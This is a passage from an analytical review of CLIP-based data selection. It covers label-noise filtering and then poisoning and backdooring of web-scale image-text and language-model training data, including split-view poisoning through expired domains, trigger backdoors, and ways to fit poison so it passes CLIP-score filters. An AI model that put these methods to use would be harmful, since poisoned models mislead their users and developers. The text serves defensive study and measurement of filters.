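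Training on a random 90% subset would test whether selection causes the gain. Measuring effective robustness would show whether the models improved on drawings by more than their accuracy on ordinary photos predicts. Without these comparisons, the results show only that dropping a well-chosen tenth of ImageNet does no harm under distribution shift, and perhaps helps a little.

### What CLIP already knows

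The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other selection methods learn only from the dataset at hand, whereas CLIP was also trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy gives an idea of how much it had already learned. Feng and colleagues measured 63.72% on CIFAR-100 for the small ViT-B/32 model, using several descriptive prompts per class. Classifiers trained on CLIP-selected subsets of the mislabelled CIFAR-100 reached 46.05% and 58.34%, so using CLIP itself as the classifier would have been more accurate.

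The gap is wider on Tiny-ImageNet. In *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that keeps an image if CLIP's zero-shot classifier agrees with its label. It kept 60.81% of the correctly labelled images, which means CLIP classified that share of them correctly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained on the whole clean dataset reached only 49.36% accuracy.

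Selection can still be useful. A ResNet-50 is smaller than CLIP, and when trained on 90% of clean CIFAR-100 it reached 78.98% accuracy, well above CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. But for a badly labelled dataset, using CLIP directly or fine-tuning it might give a better classifier.

A fairer test of the text itself would let the image-only method use CLIP too. Feng and colleagues did this by training a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors with the noisy labels, then comparing how well it and the zero-shot classifier identified correct labels. The zero-shot classifier gradually pulled ahead as the share of wrong labels grew, because those labels harmed the trained classifier but weren't used by the zero-shot one. The zero-shot classifier is instead vulnerable to poorly worded prompts and subjects that CLIP has learned little about.

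CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is only 39.73% on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites in 14 classes. Adapters may improve this, but they have to learn from the dataset's faulty labels. A selection based on CLIP could therefore discard many good images, especially in classes that CLIP confuses.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's biases may carry over to the selected data, but they don't measure this. In their web audit, Hong and colleagues found different pass rates for different groups of people, so it would be worth counting the images the method removes from each class and from each group within a class.

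### Cleaning labels without shrinking the dataset

Other researchers use CLIP to find wrong labels but try to keep all the correctly labelled images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Using Collaborative Sample Selection and Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023), for example, combines CLIP's prediction for each image with the image's training loss to estimate the probability that its label is right.

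The simple agreement filter that Wei and colleagues tested is strict. On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, 99.83% of the labels it kept were right, but it kept only 63.62% of the correctly labelled images. The usual alternative, which keeps images with a small training loss, kept 96.79% of the correctly labelled images, and 97.24% of the labels it kept were right.

Wei and colleagues' own method, DeFT, gets closer to having both:

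1. It learns two texts for each class, a positive one that should fit the class and a negative one that serves as a threshold.
2. It keeps an image if the image is more similar to the positive text of its class than to the negative one.
3. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on the images it kept.

In the same test, DeFT kept 97.77% of the good images, and 99.51% of the labels it kept were correct. The fine-tuned CLIP model reached 89.38% accuracy. A threshold that adapts to each image thus keeps most of the good images that the simple filter discards.

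Feng and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and use it only to choose a safe starting set. They train a separate, smaller network on the images that pass several checks, then gradually add or relabel the others when that network is confident. This gave 78.20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, and 63.11% with 90% wrong labels. The first figure is about 20 percentage points above what Yang and colleagues got from their 30% subset. The comparison isn't fair, because Feng's method uses nearly the whole dataset and Yang's discards most of it, but it shows that a small subset leaves out many useful images.

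### Random errors and human errors

Random wrong labels are easy to spot because they usually name something very different from what the image shows. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five similar classes, so a random wrong label comes from the right group only about 4% of the time. An apple is as likely to be labelled "bridge" as "pear". People are more likely to mistake an apple for a pear than for a bridge, and CLIP has to distinguish similar classes to catch that mistake.

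Wei and colleagues also tested artificial label errors that depend on the image's content, which are more realistic. Even with 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, 99.81% of the labels that the simple agreement filter kept were correct. The figure for DeFT was 94.08%, but it kept far more of the correctly labelled images.

Human labelling errors lower accuracy more than random errors do. CIFAR-100N has the same images as CIFAR-100 but uses labels from paid online workers, about 40% of which are wrong. DeFT reached 79.04% accuracy on it, compared with 88.17% on CIFAR-100 with 40% random errors. It still beat ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100N by 6.6 points. On WebVision, a set of images from web searches, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.5 points, and on Clothing1M it beat the best other method by 0.3 points.

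Feng and colleagues got a similar result on Clothing1M. Their standard method reached 73.41%, below the 74.84% of an earlier method, and matched it only when combined with another training technique. They suggest that selecting samples may not be the best approach for datasets with very similar classes.

Yang and colleagues tested their subsets only with random wrong labels, which are the easiest kind of error to filter out. The share of wrong labels in the CLIP-selected subsets, 0.3%, would therefore probably be higher with human mistakes. Newer work often includes real labelling errors. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026), for example, tests its selection method on CIFAR-100N, WebVision and Clothing1M as well as on artificial errors.

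### Later comparisons

Two follow-ups from 2025 by some of the same researchers reselect the training images in every epoch. One of them (Yang and colleagues) combines CLIP similarity with training loss, and reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet using 60% of the images per epoch. Training on all the data gave 76.4%, and InfoBatch, which relies on the loss alone, gave 76.5%, so CLIP again seems to add little on clean data.

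At least for small subsets, changing the subset during training improves accuracy more than choosing it carefully. With 30% of CIFAR-100, the best fixed subset in the comparison gave 70.4% accuracy. Drawing a new random 30% every epoch gave 74.4%, and the proposed method gave 77.4%.

The other follow-up, *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), uses CLIP similarity to avoid mislabelled images while favouring images from sparse regions, and slightly alters each selected image. A ResNet-50 trained on 70% of Tiny-ImageNet per epoch reached 49.4% accuracy, against 45.0% with the full dataset. However, the earlier CLIP paper reports 49.36% for the same network on the full dataset, so most of the gain may come from a weaker baseline.

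Neither follow-up includes the original CLIP-based method in its main comparison. The method is also missing from the baselines of *RL-Selector*, from Liu and Han's benchmark of 11 methods, and from the CIFAR comparison in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026). Its accuracy figures still come from its authors' experiments, though they have released their code for others to check.

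## How poisoned pairs enter web datasets and what they do to a model

A few poisoned pairs can change how a CLIP model classifies a chosen photo, and a few hundred can plant a backdoor. Carlini and Terzis showed this in 2021 on models they trained themselves, but did not explain how an attacker would get the pairs into a real dataset. Later work found a cheap way to do so using lapsed web addresses. This method is a particular problem for CLIP filtering because the images change after the filter has scored them.

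### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on CC3M and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos. For targeted poisoning, they chose a random photo and a random ImageNet class, then added pairs that combined the photo with captions about that class. With three such pairs in CC3M, or 0.0001% of the data, the trained model had a 40% chance of assigning the photo to the chosen class.

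For the backdoor, they added a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the image to many different photos and gave them all captions about one class. With 300 of these pairs, or 0.01% of CC3M, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, describe almost perfect success at the same share.

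The patch makes a backdoored model rate unrelated images as similar. In one of Carlini and Terzis's models, two unrelated photos typically had a similarity of about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78. The model had learned to give the patch more weight than anything else in the picture. Poisoning did not significantly reduce any of the models' accuracy on ordinary images.

Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

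### Why so little is enough

Earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers needed to poison about 1% of the training data, a hundred times the share in the CLIP backdoor. Carlini and Terzis suggest that overfitting explains the difference. CLIP models fit their training pairs much better than new ones, so a model can memorise a wrong association from a few examples. It probably also helps that the target photo appears nowhere else in the training data, so training never moves its vector towards a correct caption.

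CLIP is in one respect harder to attack than a classifier. Someone who mislabels an image in a classifier's training data directly sets the answer the classifier learns. CLIP has no fixed labels, so training can bring a mismatched image and caption together by moving either one's vector, and the attack works only if the image's vector moves.

The difference is also smaller when counted in images rather than percentages. On a dataset with 50,000 images, such as CIFAR-100, 1% is 500 images, not far from the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used. Their attack worked about as well when they cut their dataset from 3 million pairs to 50,000 and kept the 300 poisoned ones. Much of the gap between 1% and 0.01% may therefore come from the size of web datasets. The comparison is also uneven, since Carlini and Terzis used mismatched pairs rather than clean-label ones.

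### Images that change after the curator has seen them

An attacker who puts pairs online before a crawl can't be sure that the crawler will find them or that the filter will keep them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe a more reliable method. Many web datasets, like LAION's, are only lists of links and captions, so people may download the images years after the curator saw them. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. This is called **split-view poisoning**, because the curator and the trainer see different data. The attacker controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list.

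Expired domains are common, especially in older datasets. They hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a 2021 predecessor of LAION-5B, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 set of celebrity faces. At 2023 prices, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year.

Even a new dataset can be open to poisoning. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

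Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year to find out whether people still download these datasets. By a conservative count, at least 29 people or groups a month downloaded CC3M, and at least 10 downloaded LAION-400M. The researchers' server returned only error messages, so nobody received poisoned images from it.

They tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they took 1,000 images whose captions named the class and replaced them with one unrelated photo. They then trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on the altered data, and the model assigned six of the ten photos to the intended class. Each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset.

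The same training run also included ten harmless photos paired with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which uses CLIP vectors, wrongly flagged nine of the ten when it used the poisoned model.

The 60% success rate means that the attack worked on six of ten targets in a single model. The attack can therefore work without any control over the captions, but the rate could easily be noticeably different for another set of targets.

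Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. In CC3M, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different images, and it belonged to a reseller that served advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images, so they could have missed a small attack. A backdoor can also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues found one in CC3M, and a public model from the OpenCLIP project had learned it.

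### Old scores for new images

Split-view poisoning can bypass a CLIP filter. Gadre and colleagues publish CLIP scores with the DataComp pool, so a user can select the top 30% before downloading any images. But those scores describe the images as they were between December 2022 and March 2023. If someone replaces an image later, the pair keeps its old score. Similarly, every pair in LAION-5B has passed LAION's filter, and a pair stays in the dataset even if its image is later replaced.

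One remedy is to score the images again after downloading them. Wang and colleagues computed the CLIP score at 128 pairs per second. At that speed, rescoring the top 30% of DataComp's smallest pool would take about 8 hours. Rescoring the top 30% of the largest pool would take nearly a year on the same hardware, so the work would have to be spread over many machines.

Another is to check a **cryptographic hash**, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one pixel gives a completely different hash. DataComp's hashes use the standard SHA-256 method, and a trainer can discard any download that doesn't match. The two checks would be expected to work as follows:

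| Check after download | Unrelated replacement | Replacement that fits the caption | Same picture, resized by the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, published score only | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| New CLIP score | Usually removed | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| SHA-256 hash | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The photos in the LAION-400M experiment were unrelated to their captions, so rescoring the pairs would probably have exposed most of them. A hash check is stricter, but it can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the curator computed the hash.

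The main drawback of hash checks, shown in the last column, is that they also discard images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available images, although nearly all the changes were presumably harmless. The maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes after the researchers contacted them. In LAION-400M the check is optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

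A **perceptual hash** tolerates small changes such as resizing, so it would keep more images. But it offers little protection, because an attacker can alter a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

For their 2026 paper, Kang and colleagues could download only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool, and they attribute the missing 31.5% to dead links. Nicolicioiu and colleagues lost far fewer pairs, so the figure probably depends on when and how people download the images. A dead link can't poison a model unless someone takes over the address. But in CC3M, more than four times as many images had changed as had disappeared. If the same is true of DataComp, a hash check would now remove many more pairs than dead links have.

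### Number or share?

A larger dataset makes poisoning harder if an attack needs a certain share of the samples, but not if it needs a certain number. At 0.01%, an attacker would have to place 1.28 million images in DataComp's largest pool, which would be hard to do unnoticed. If 300 images were enough at any scale, the pool's size would offer no protection.

Carlini and Terzis tested this by varying the dataset's size while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it stayed strong up to 1 million but weakened at 2 and 3 million. The number of poisoned pairs therefore seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, but only above some minimum, which may rise with the dataset's size.

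Their targeted attacks fit neither explanation well. Three poisoned pairs among CC3M's 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while fifteen among YFCC's 15 million, the same share, succeeded 20% of the time. Some of this difference could be chance, since each rate comes from about 32 models, or the two datasets may differ in some other way that affects the attack.

The best evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models,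 the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more clean data made little difference. But further training on clean data alone slowly weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, so the order of the data can matter too.

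Nobody has run an equally clear test on image-text models at this scale. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that attack success rises with the number of poisoned samples and then levels off, but the dataset grew at the same rate, so the test can't separate the effect of number from that of share. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images, and triggers that worked poorly at a 1% share became reliable at about 5%. The number of poisoned samples rose with the share, so this test can't separate the two effects either. The language-model result may not apply exactly to CLIP, because CLIP learns by comparing each pair with the others in its batch.

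For data selection, the total number of times a model trains on poisoned samples may matter most. Souly and colleagues trained their models on each poisoned document once, while Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs, so 300 poisoned pairs produced 9,000 exposures in total. A filter that discards clean data can increase the number of exposures if the length of training stays the same.

In the earlier invented example, a pool of a million pairs contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter keeps 300,000 pairs, including 900 with plausible poison. Training on a million samples from the unfiltered pool would include 1,000 poisoned samples. Training on the same number from the filtered set repeats each pair about 3.3 times and includes 3,000 poisoned samples, an increase equal to the enrichment factor of 3. A single pass through the filtered set would include only 900.

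Enrichment may therefore be more dangerous in a setup like DataComp's, which fixes the number of samples seen, than when people select a subset to shorten training. This assumes that seeing one poisoned pair three times has about the same effect as seeing three different ones, which none of these experiments tested.

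## Which poisoned pairs a CLIP-score filter removes

A CLIP-score filter removes nearly all poisoned pairs whose text clearly doesn't match the image, and few of the others. The broadest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested several filters against 19 attacks in a comparison published in September 2026. For each attack, the CLIP-score filter removed either more than 93% of the poisoned samples or less than 27%.

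### Nineteen attacks and one cut

Li and colleagues rebuilt each attack from its paper or official code and kept its original share of poisoned samples. Eight of the attacks target models that match images with text, such as CLIP. Nine target the fine-tuning of vision-language models, which take an image and write text about it. The last two come from work on encoders trained on images alone, so they added class names as text. The datasets range from 512 samples to about 590,000, and several contain 100,000 pairs from CC3M. The CLIP score presumably comes from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with frozen weights, the model the study uses for its own method.

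Poison recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate on clean data, because a filter that removes 5% of the poisoned samples and 5% of the clean ones does no better than removing samples at random. The CLIP-score filter removed between 3.5% and 5.2% of the clean data in every test, which is consistent with discarding the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset.

The table gives results for 12 of the attacks, in per cent. It also includes VDC, a filter that questions a vision-language model about each image.

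| Attack | Poisoned samples | CLIP score: poison removed | CLIP score: clean removed | VDC: poison removed | VDC: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | One photo, captions about another class | 100.0 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| MM-Poison | Photos of one class, captions about another | 99.7 | 4.7 | 99.2 | 10.1 |
| BadCLIP | Trigger in the image, text about the target class | 97.7 | 3.6 | 94.9 | 31.0 |
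| Patch backdoor | Patch in the image, captions about one class | 97.4 | 4.6 | 98.4 | 31.0 |
| VL-Trojan | Trigger in the image, answer chosen by the attacker | 96.6 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Well-written captions about the wrong class | 93.7 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 31.1 |
| BadCLIP++ | Small trigger, samples already close to the target | 26.3 | 4.9 | 89.7 | 31.0 |
| PoisonedEncoder | Poisoned images with class names as text | 18.2 | 3.7 | 35.4 | 24.0 |
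| Text-Guided Backdoor | Ordinary word as trigger, slightly altered images | 9.1 | 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| TokenSwap | Captions that misstate how objects relate | 6.3 | 3.9 | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Shadowcast | Subtly altered photos, text that fits what people see | 0.0 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 23.4 |
| MP-Nav | As Shadowcast, with better-chosen samples | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| Mean of all 19 | | 36.5 | 4.6 | 46.9 | 23.0 |

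For the seven attacks not shown, the CLIP-score filter removed between 1% and 13% of the poisoned pairs. The overall mean of 36.5% is a poor summary, because the filter removed an average of 97.5% in the first six attacks and 8.4% in the other thirteen.

Some of the low removal rates are less bad than they look. Half of the samples in the TokenSwap dataset are poisoned, so a filter that discards 5% of the data could remove at most about 10% of the poison. The same limit seems to apply to TrojVLM. The filter missed most of the poison in BadCLIP++, but it was still five times as likely to remove a poisoned pair as a clean one.

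The filter removed no poisoned samples from either attack, but this is stronger evidence of failure for Shadowcast than for MP-Nav. The published rates are consistent with 100 poisoned samples for Shadowcast and 20 for MP-Nav. A random 5% cut would remove about five of the 100 Shadowcast samples, so removing none is a clear failure. The same cut would miss all 20 MP-Nav samples about a third of the time, so that result could be due to chance.

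### Sheep, aeroplanes and presidents

MM-Poison is typical of the attacks that the score detects. In one version, described in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) paired captions about sheep with photos of aeroplanes and fine-tuned CLIP on a dataset containing 125 such pairs, or 0.08% of the total. The model then returned an aeroplane among its top five images for 86% of new captions about sheep, compared with 9% of randomly chosen captions.

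The paper also tests filtering the data before training, using a CLIP model of a different size from the one under attack. Clean pairs scored around 0.25 and poisoned pairs around 0.15, a large gap on this scale. Discarding every pair below 0.20 and retraining moved the highest-ranked aeroplane image from about 2nd to 49th in the results for sheep, while ordinary searches worked almost as well as before. The paper attributes the filter's success to the mismatch between image and text in the poisoned pairs.

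*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) creates poisoned pairs with no visible mismatch between image and text. One example starts with a photo of Joe Biden and an accurate description that names him. The attack changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for a vision encoder to represent the photo much like one of Donald Trump. A vision-language model trained on such samples learns to connect Trump's features with Biden's name, and later identifies photos of Trump as Biden. In another version, the model describes junk food as healthy. As few as 50 poisoned samples, added to a clean set of 3,500, were enough.

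The hidden change apparently doesn't confuse the filter's encoder enough to put any of the samples in the bottom 5% of scores. *Nightshade* (2023), which describes an attack on image generators, offers an explanation for a similar result. Its pixel changes strongly affect the features that an image generator uses, which may capture fine detail, but have little effect on models like CLIP, which mainly capture the general content of a picture. Such a filter would still recognise Biden in an altered photo of him.

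*MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on attacks of this kind by choosing which concepts and samples to poison, where earlier attacks picked them at random. This makes the attack more effective without making the captions any less accurate.

For a CLIP-score filter to remove a poisoned pair, the mismatch between text and image has to be large. BadSem, which is not in the table, relies on a mismatch in meaning, but filtering by CLIP score removed only 13% of its poison. TokenSwap's captions presumably name the right objects and get only the relations between them wrong. Hessel and colleagues found the same weakness with captions that had a single wrong noun.

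An attacker can also reduce the mismatch between image and caption by choosing suitable images. *BadCLIP++* (2026) combines a tiny trigger that resembles a QR code with images that are already close to the target class. The attack almost always succeeds with 0.3% of the data poisoned. This choice of images may explain why filtering by CLIP score removed 26% of its poisoned pairs, compared with 98% for the older BadCLIP.

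However, BadCLIP may not belong among the detectable attacks. In a separate test, Li and colleagues set a CLIP-score threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, and it flagged only 2% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs. Typical scores were almost identical for clean and poisoned pairs. This contradicts the 97.7% in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the poisoned pairs in the two tests were built differently. If the second result is correct, the score reliably detects only five of the 19 attacks.

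### Natural text for the wrong picture

ToxicTextCLIP's captions are written to sound natural, which might seem likely to help them evade the score. The attack pairs a photo of one class with a fluent caption about another, and selects captions whose background details also suit the false class. Judged by perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model predicts more easily, these captions are more fluent than the original web captions (409 compared with 755).

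With a training set of a million pairs from CC3M, *ToxicTextCLIP* made the model assign 23 of 24 chosen photos to the wrong class, compared with 15 for an earlier method that used existing captions. Three defences applied during or after training still left success rates of 64% to 75%.

The plain CLIP score removed 93.7% of the poisoned pairs in Li and colleagues' comparison. Suppose a photo of a cat has the caption "a small sailing boat leaving the harbour at dawn". A filter that checked only captions would have no reason to discard the pair, but CLIP compares the caption with the photo and should give the mismatch a low score. To evade the filter, an attacker needs a caption that is plausible for that particular image.

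### After training on the filtered data

Li and colleagues compared models trained on the filtered data with models trained on the unfiltered data. In five of the six attacks where the CLIP-score filter had high recall, removing most of the poison ended the attack or came close. The success rate fell by 100 percentage points for targeted poisoning, by 96 for VL-Trojan, and by 69.5 out of about 70 for BadCLIP. For the patch backdoor and MM-Poison, the reduction was equal or close to that of TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' own filter, which detects poison from patterns across many samples and removed at least 99.5% of it in both attacks.

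The sixth attack was ToxicTextCLIP. In this table, each cell gives the share of poison removed, in per cent, followed by the change in attack success, in percentage points:

| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7 / −46.1 | 93.8 / +0.1 | 91.3 / +0.9 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3 / −4.6 | 89.7 / −24.0 | 100.0 / −88.2 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 18.2 / −100.0 | 35.4 / 0.0 | 100.0 / −100.0 |

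All three filters removed more than 90% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisoned pairs, but only the CLIP-score filter weakened the attack. The recall figures are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned pairs, which would leave 57 after the CLIP-score filter, 56 after VDC and 78 after TraceGuard. Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with three poisoned pairs, so a few dozen can be enough.

The CLIP score and VDC left almost the same number of pairs, so something else must explain the difference in their results. It may depend on which pairs were left, such as whether they covered a few targets or many. Chance also plays a part, because the unfiltered attack succeeded 93% of the time in one experiment and 81% in another.

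Discarding clean samples can also make an attack more successful. When Li and colleagues removed randomly chosen clean pairs, and no poisoned ones, from the ToxicTextCLIP data, the attack's success rate rose from 81% to 94%. They trained only one model for each condition, so the size of this effect is uncertain. An increase is plausible, though, because fewer correct pairs remain to counteract the poisoned ones.

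BadCLIP++ shows more clearly that an attack can still work when a filter misses a few poisoned pairs. VDC removed 269 of the attack's 300 poisoned pairs, but with the other 31 left in, the attack still succeeded about 67% of the time, compared with about 91% without a filter. When TraceGuard removed all 300, the success rate fell to about 3%.

PoisonedEncoder failed after the CLIP-score filter removed less than a fifth of its poison. But its success rate was always 0% or 100% in these experiments, which suggests that very few targets were tested, so a small change in the data could tip the result either way. The Text-Guided Backdoor's success rate fell by 48 points after the filter removed only 9% of its poison. This is weak evidence that the filter worked, because accuracy on clean data also fell by 14 points and the attack's success without any filter varied widely between training runs.

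The filter lowered the success rate of the Shadowcast attack by only 0.17 percentage points, from about 97%.

### Asking a model what it sees

A single similarity score is a crude way to check whether a text fits an image. *VDC* (2023) describes a more thorough check, meant to find both mislabelled and poisoned images:

1. A language model and a set of templates produce questions about the label. For the label "boat", one might be whether the picture shows a vessel on water.
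2. A vision-language model answers the questions by looking at the image.
3. The method measures how well the answers match the label and discards the image if they match poorly.

The reasoning is that a trigger doesn't change what a picture shows. A photo of a cat with a small patch in the corner is still a photo of a cat, so the label "boat" remains wrong.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, VDC had a higher mean recall than the CLIP score (46.9% against 36.5%) but discarded five times as much clean data. In the thirteen attacks that the CLIP score largely missed, VDC removed on average 30% of the poisoned samples and 22% of the clean ones, which is not much better than discarding samples at random.

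BadCLIP++ was the main exception, with 90% of the poisoned samples removed along with 31% of the clean data. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, VDC removed 75% of the poisoned samples but also 66% of the clean ones. It removed a smaller share of Shadowcast's poisoned samples than of the clean data, so poisoned samples made up a larger share of the dataset after filtering.

VDC also failed on targeted poisoning, which should have been easy to filter because the captions describe something unrelated to the photo. The CLIP score removed every poisoned pair, while VDC removed 32% of them, about the same as the 31% of clean pairs it removed. The paper doesn't explain this failure, and VDC did well on the patch backdoor, which uses similar captions and the same source of clean data.

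A better vision-language model would probably discard fewer clean samples and might fix that failure. It would not help much against Shadowcast, because a model that correctly recognises Biden in the altered photo would give a high score to a text that names him.

### Stricter cuts

Web curation often discards 70% of the pairs, rather than the 5% discarded in this comparison, so the recall figures don't apply to it directly. A stricter cut by the same score removes at least as much poison, but also more clean data. Even discarding 70% of the pairs at random would remove 70% of the poisoned ones on average.

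Li and colleagues' separate test gives some idea of how a CLIP-score filter would affect plausible poison. In four of the five attacks tested, the median CLIP score of the poisoned pairs was almost the same as that of the clean pairs. If the rest of the scores overlap as closely, a cut at any level removes about equal shares of both. A filter that keeps the top 30% would then remove about 70% of the poisoned pairs, but also about 70% of the clean ones. For BadCLIP++, removing 70% of the poisoned pairs would leave 90, nearly three times as many as VDC left.

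This estimate may be too optimistic for a raw web crawl. The datasets in the comparison consist mostly of carefully captioned images, whereas a crawl contains many pairs with useless text. An accurate caption would rank higher in a crawl, so a poisoned pair with an accurate caption would be more likely to survive the filter than a typical clean pair.

No published experiment seems to have added known poison to a web-scale pool, kept the top 30% by CLIP score and trained a model on the result. *Nightshade* comes a little closer by testing a filter that discards 10% of the clean data. The filter removed 47% of the poisoned samples, and 63% of what it removed was poison. These figures imply that poison made up about a quarter of the test data. Poison would be a far smaller share of a real crawl, so nearly everything the filter removed would be clean.

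*Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) describes another attack on image generators, which creates matching images and captions and checks them with CLIP. Before that check, the pairs' average score was 0.33, and about 78% scored above 0.3, the cut-off used for LAION-400M according to Hong and colleagues. DataComp's top-30% cut with ViT-B/32 is slightly looser, so more of the pairs would pass it if the scores came from the same model. The 78% covers clean and poisoned pairs together, so the rate for the poisoned pairs alone could differ.

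Researchers have tested complete curation pipelines for text and code on material that people put online to spoil training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty material to web crawlers, and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. A public pipeline for curating code kept 93.6% of the service's output, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline doesn't use CLIP, but it has a similar weakness because it checks whether a file looks like normal code, not whether the code is correct. Tools for poisoning images are also in circulation, including Nightshade, which was downloaded 250,000 times in the first five days after its release.

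## How an attacker can fit poisoned data to the selection score

In Li and colleagues' comparison, much of the plausible poisoned data scored about as well as clean data. An attacker can try for higher scores by testing poisoned pairs on the public model before publishing them. If the poisoned pairs outscore most clean pairs, a strict filter increases their share of the training data. Researchers have demonstrated this whole attack against methods that select text data, but only parts of it against CLIP.

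### How far a filter can concentrate poison

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, write the enrichment factor in terms of two survival rates. Let $r$ be the share of the candidate pool that is poisoned, $S_p$ the share of poisoned samples that survive selection, and $S_c$ the share of clean samples that do. Then

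$$E=\frac{S_p}{r\,S_p+(1-r)\,S_c}$$

The denominator is the fraction of the whole pool that selection keeps, which is the selection ratio. Enrichment is therefore the fraction of poisoned samples that selection keeps, divided by the selection ratio.

Suppose that 1,280 of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool are poisoned (r = 0.0001) and that a filter keeps the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. At DataComp's fixed training length, the model sees each surviving pair about 3.3 times:

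| Poison that survives | Poisoned pairs kept | Enrichment factor | Times the model sees a poisoned pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26 | 0.07 | 85 |
| 30% | 384 | 1 | 1,280 |
| 90% | 1,152 | 3 | 3,840 |
| 100% | 1,280 | 3.33 | 4,267 |

Without a filter, the model would train on a poisoned pair 1,280 times, the same as at 30% survival. The last row is the ceiling, because enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the selection ratio. That limit is 3.3 for a filter that keeps 30% of the data, 10 for one that keeps 10%, and 1.05 for one that keeps 95%. An attacker therefore gains more from passing a stricter filter, though it is harder to pass.

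The share of the poison that clears the cut-off matters more than the poison's average score. For example, DataComp's cut-off with ViT-B/32 is 0.281, and two hypothetical sets of 100 poisoned pairs could both average 0.27. If every pair in the first set scores 0.27, none survive. If half the pairs in the second set score 0.24 and half score 0.30, 50 survive and the enrichment factor is 1.67.

### Logos that barely change the score

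In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended small logos into pictures without changing the captions. An image generator fine-tuned on these pictures adds the logo to its own images, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. In their scenario, a company uploads an attractive dataset to a sharing site, and people who train on it advertise the company without knowing it.

The logos changed the CLIP score by an average of 0.008. If the score came from ViT-B/32, a pair that started at 0.300 would fall to about 0.292 and still pass DataComp's top-30% cut. Jang and colleagues write that an attacker could easily bypass CLIP filtering by starting with images that score well. They didn't run such a filter, but their claim follows fairly directly from the small change in score. Checking the images one at a time didn't help much either, since GPT-4o rejected the poisoned images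 about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals.

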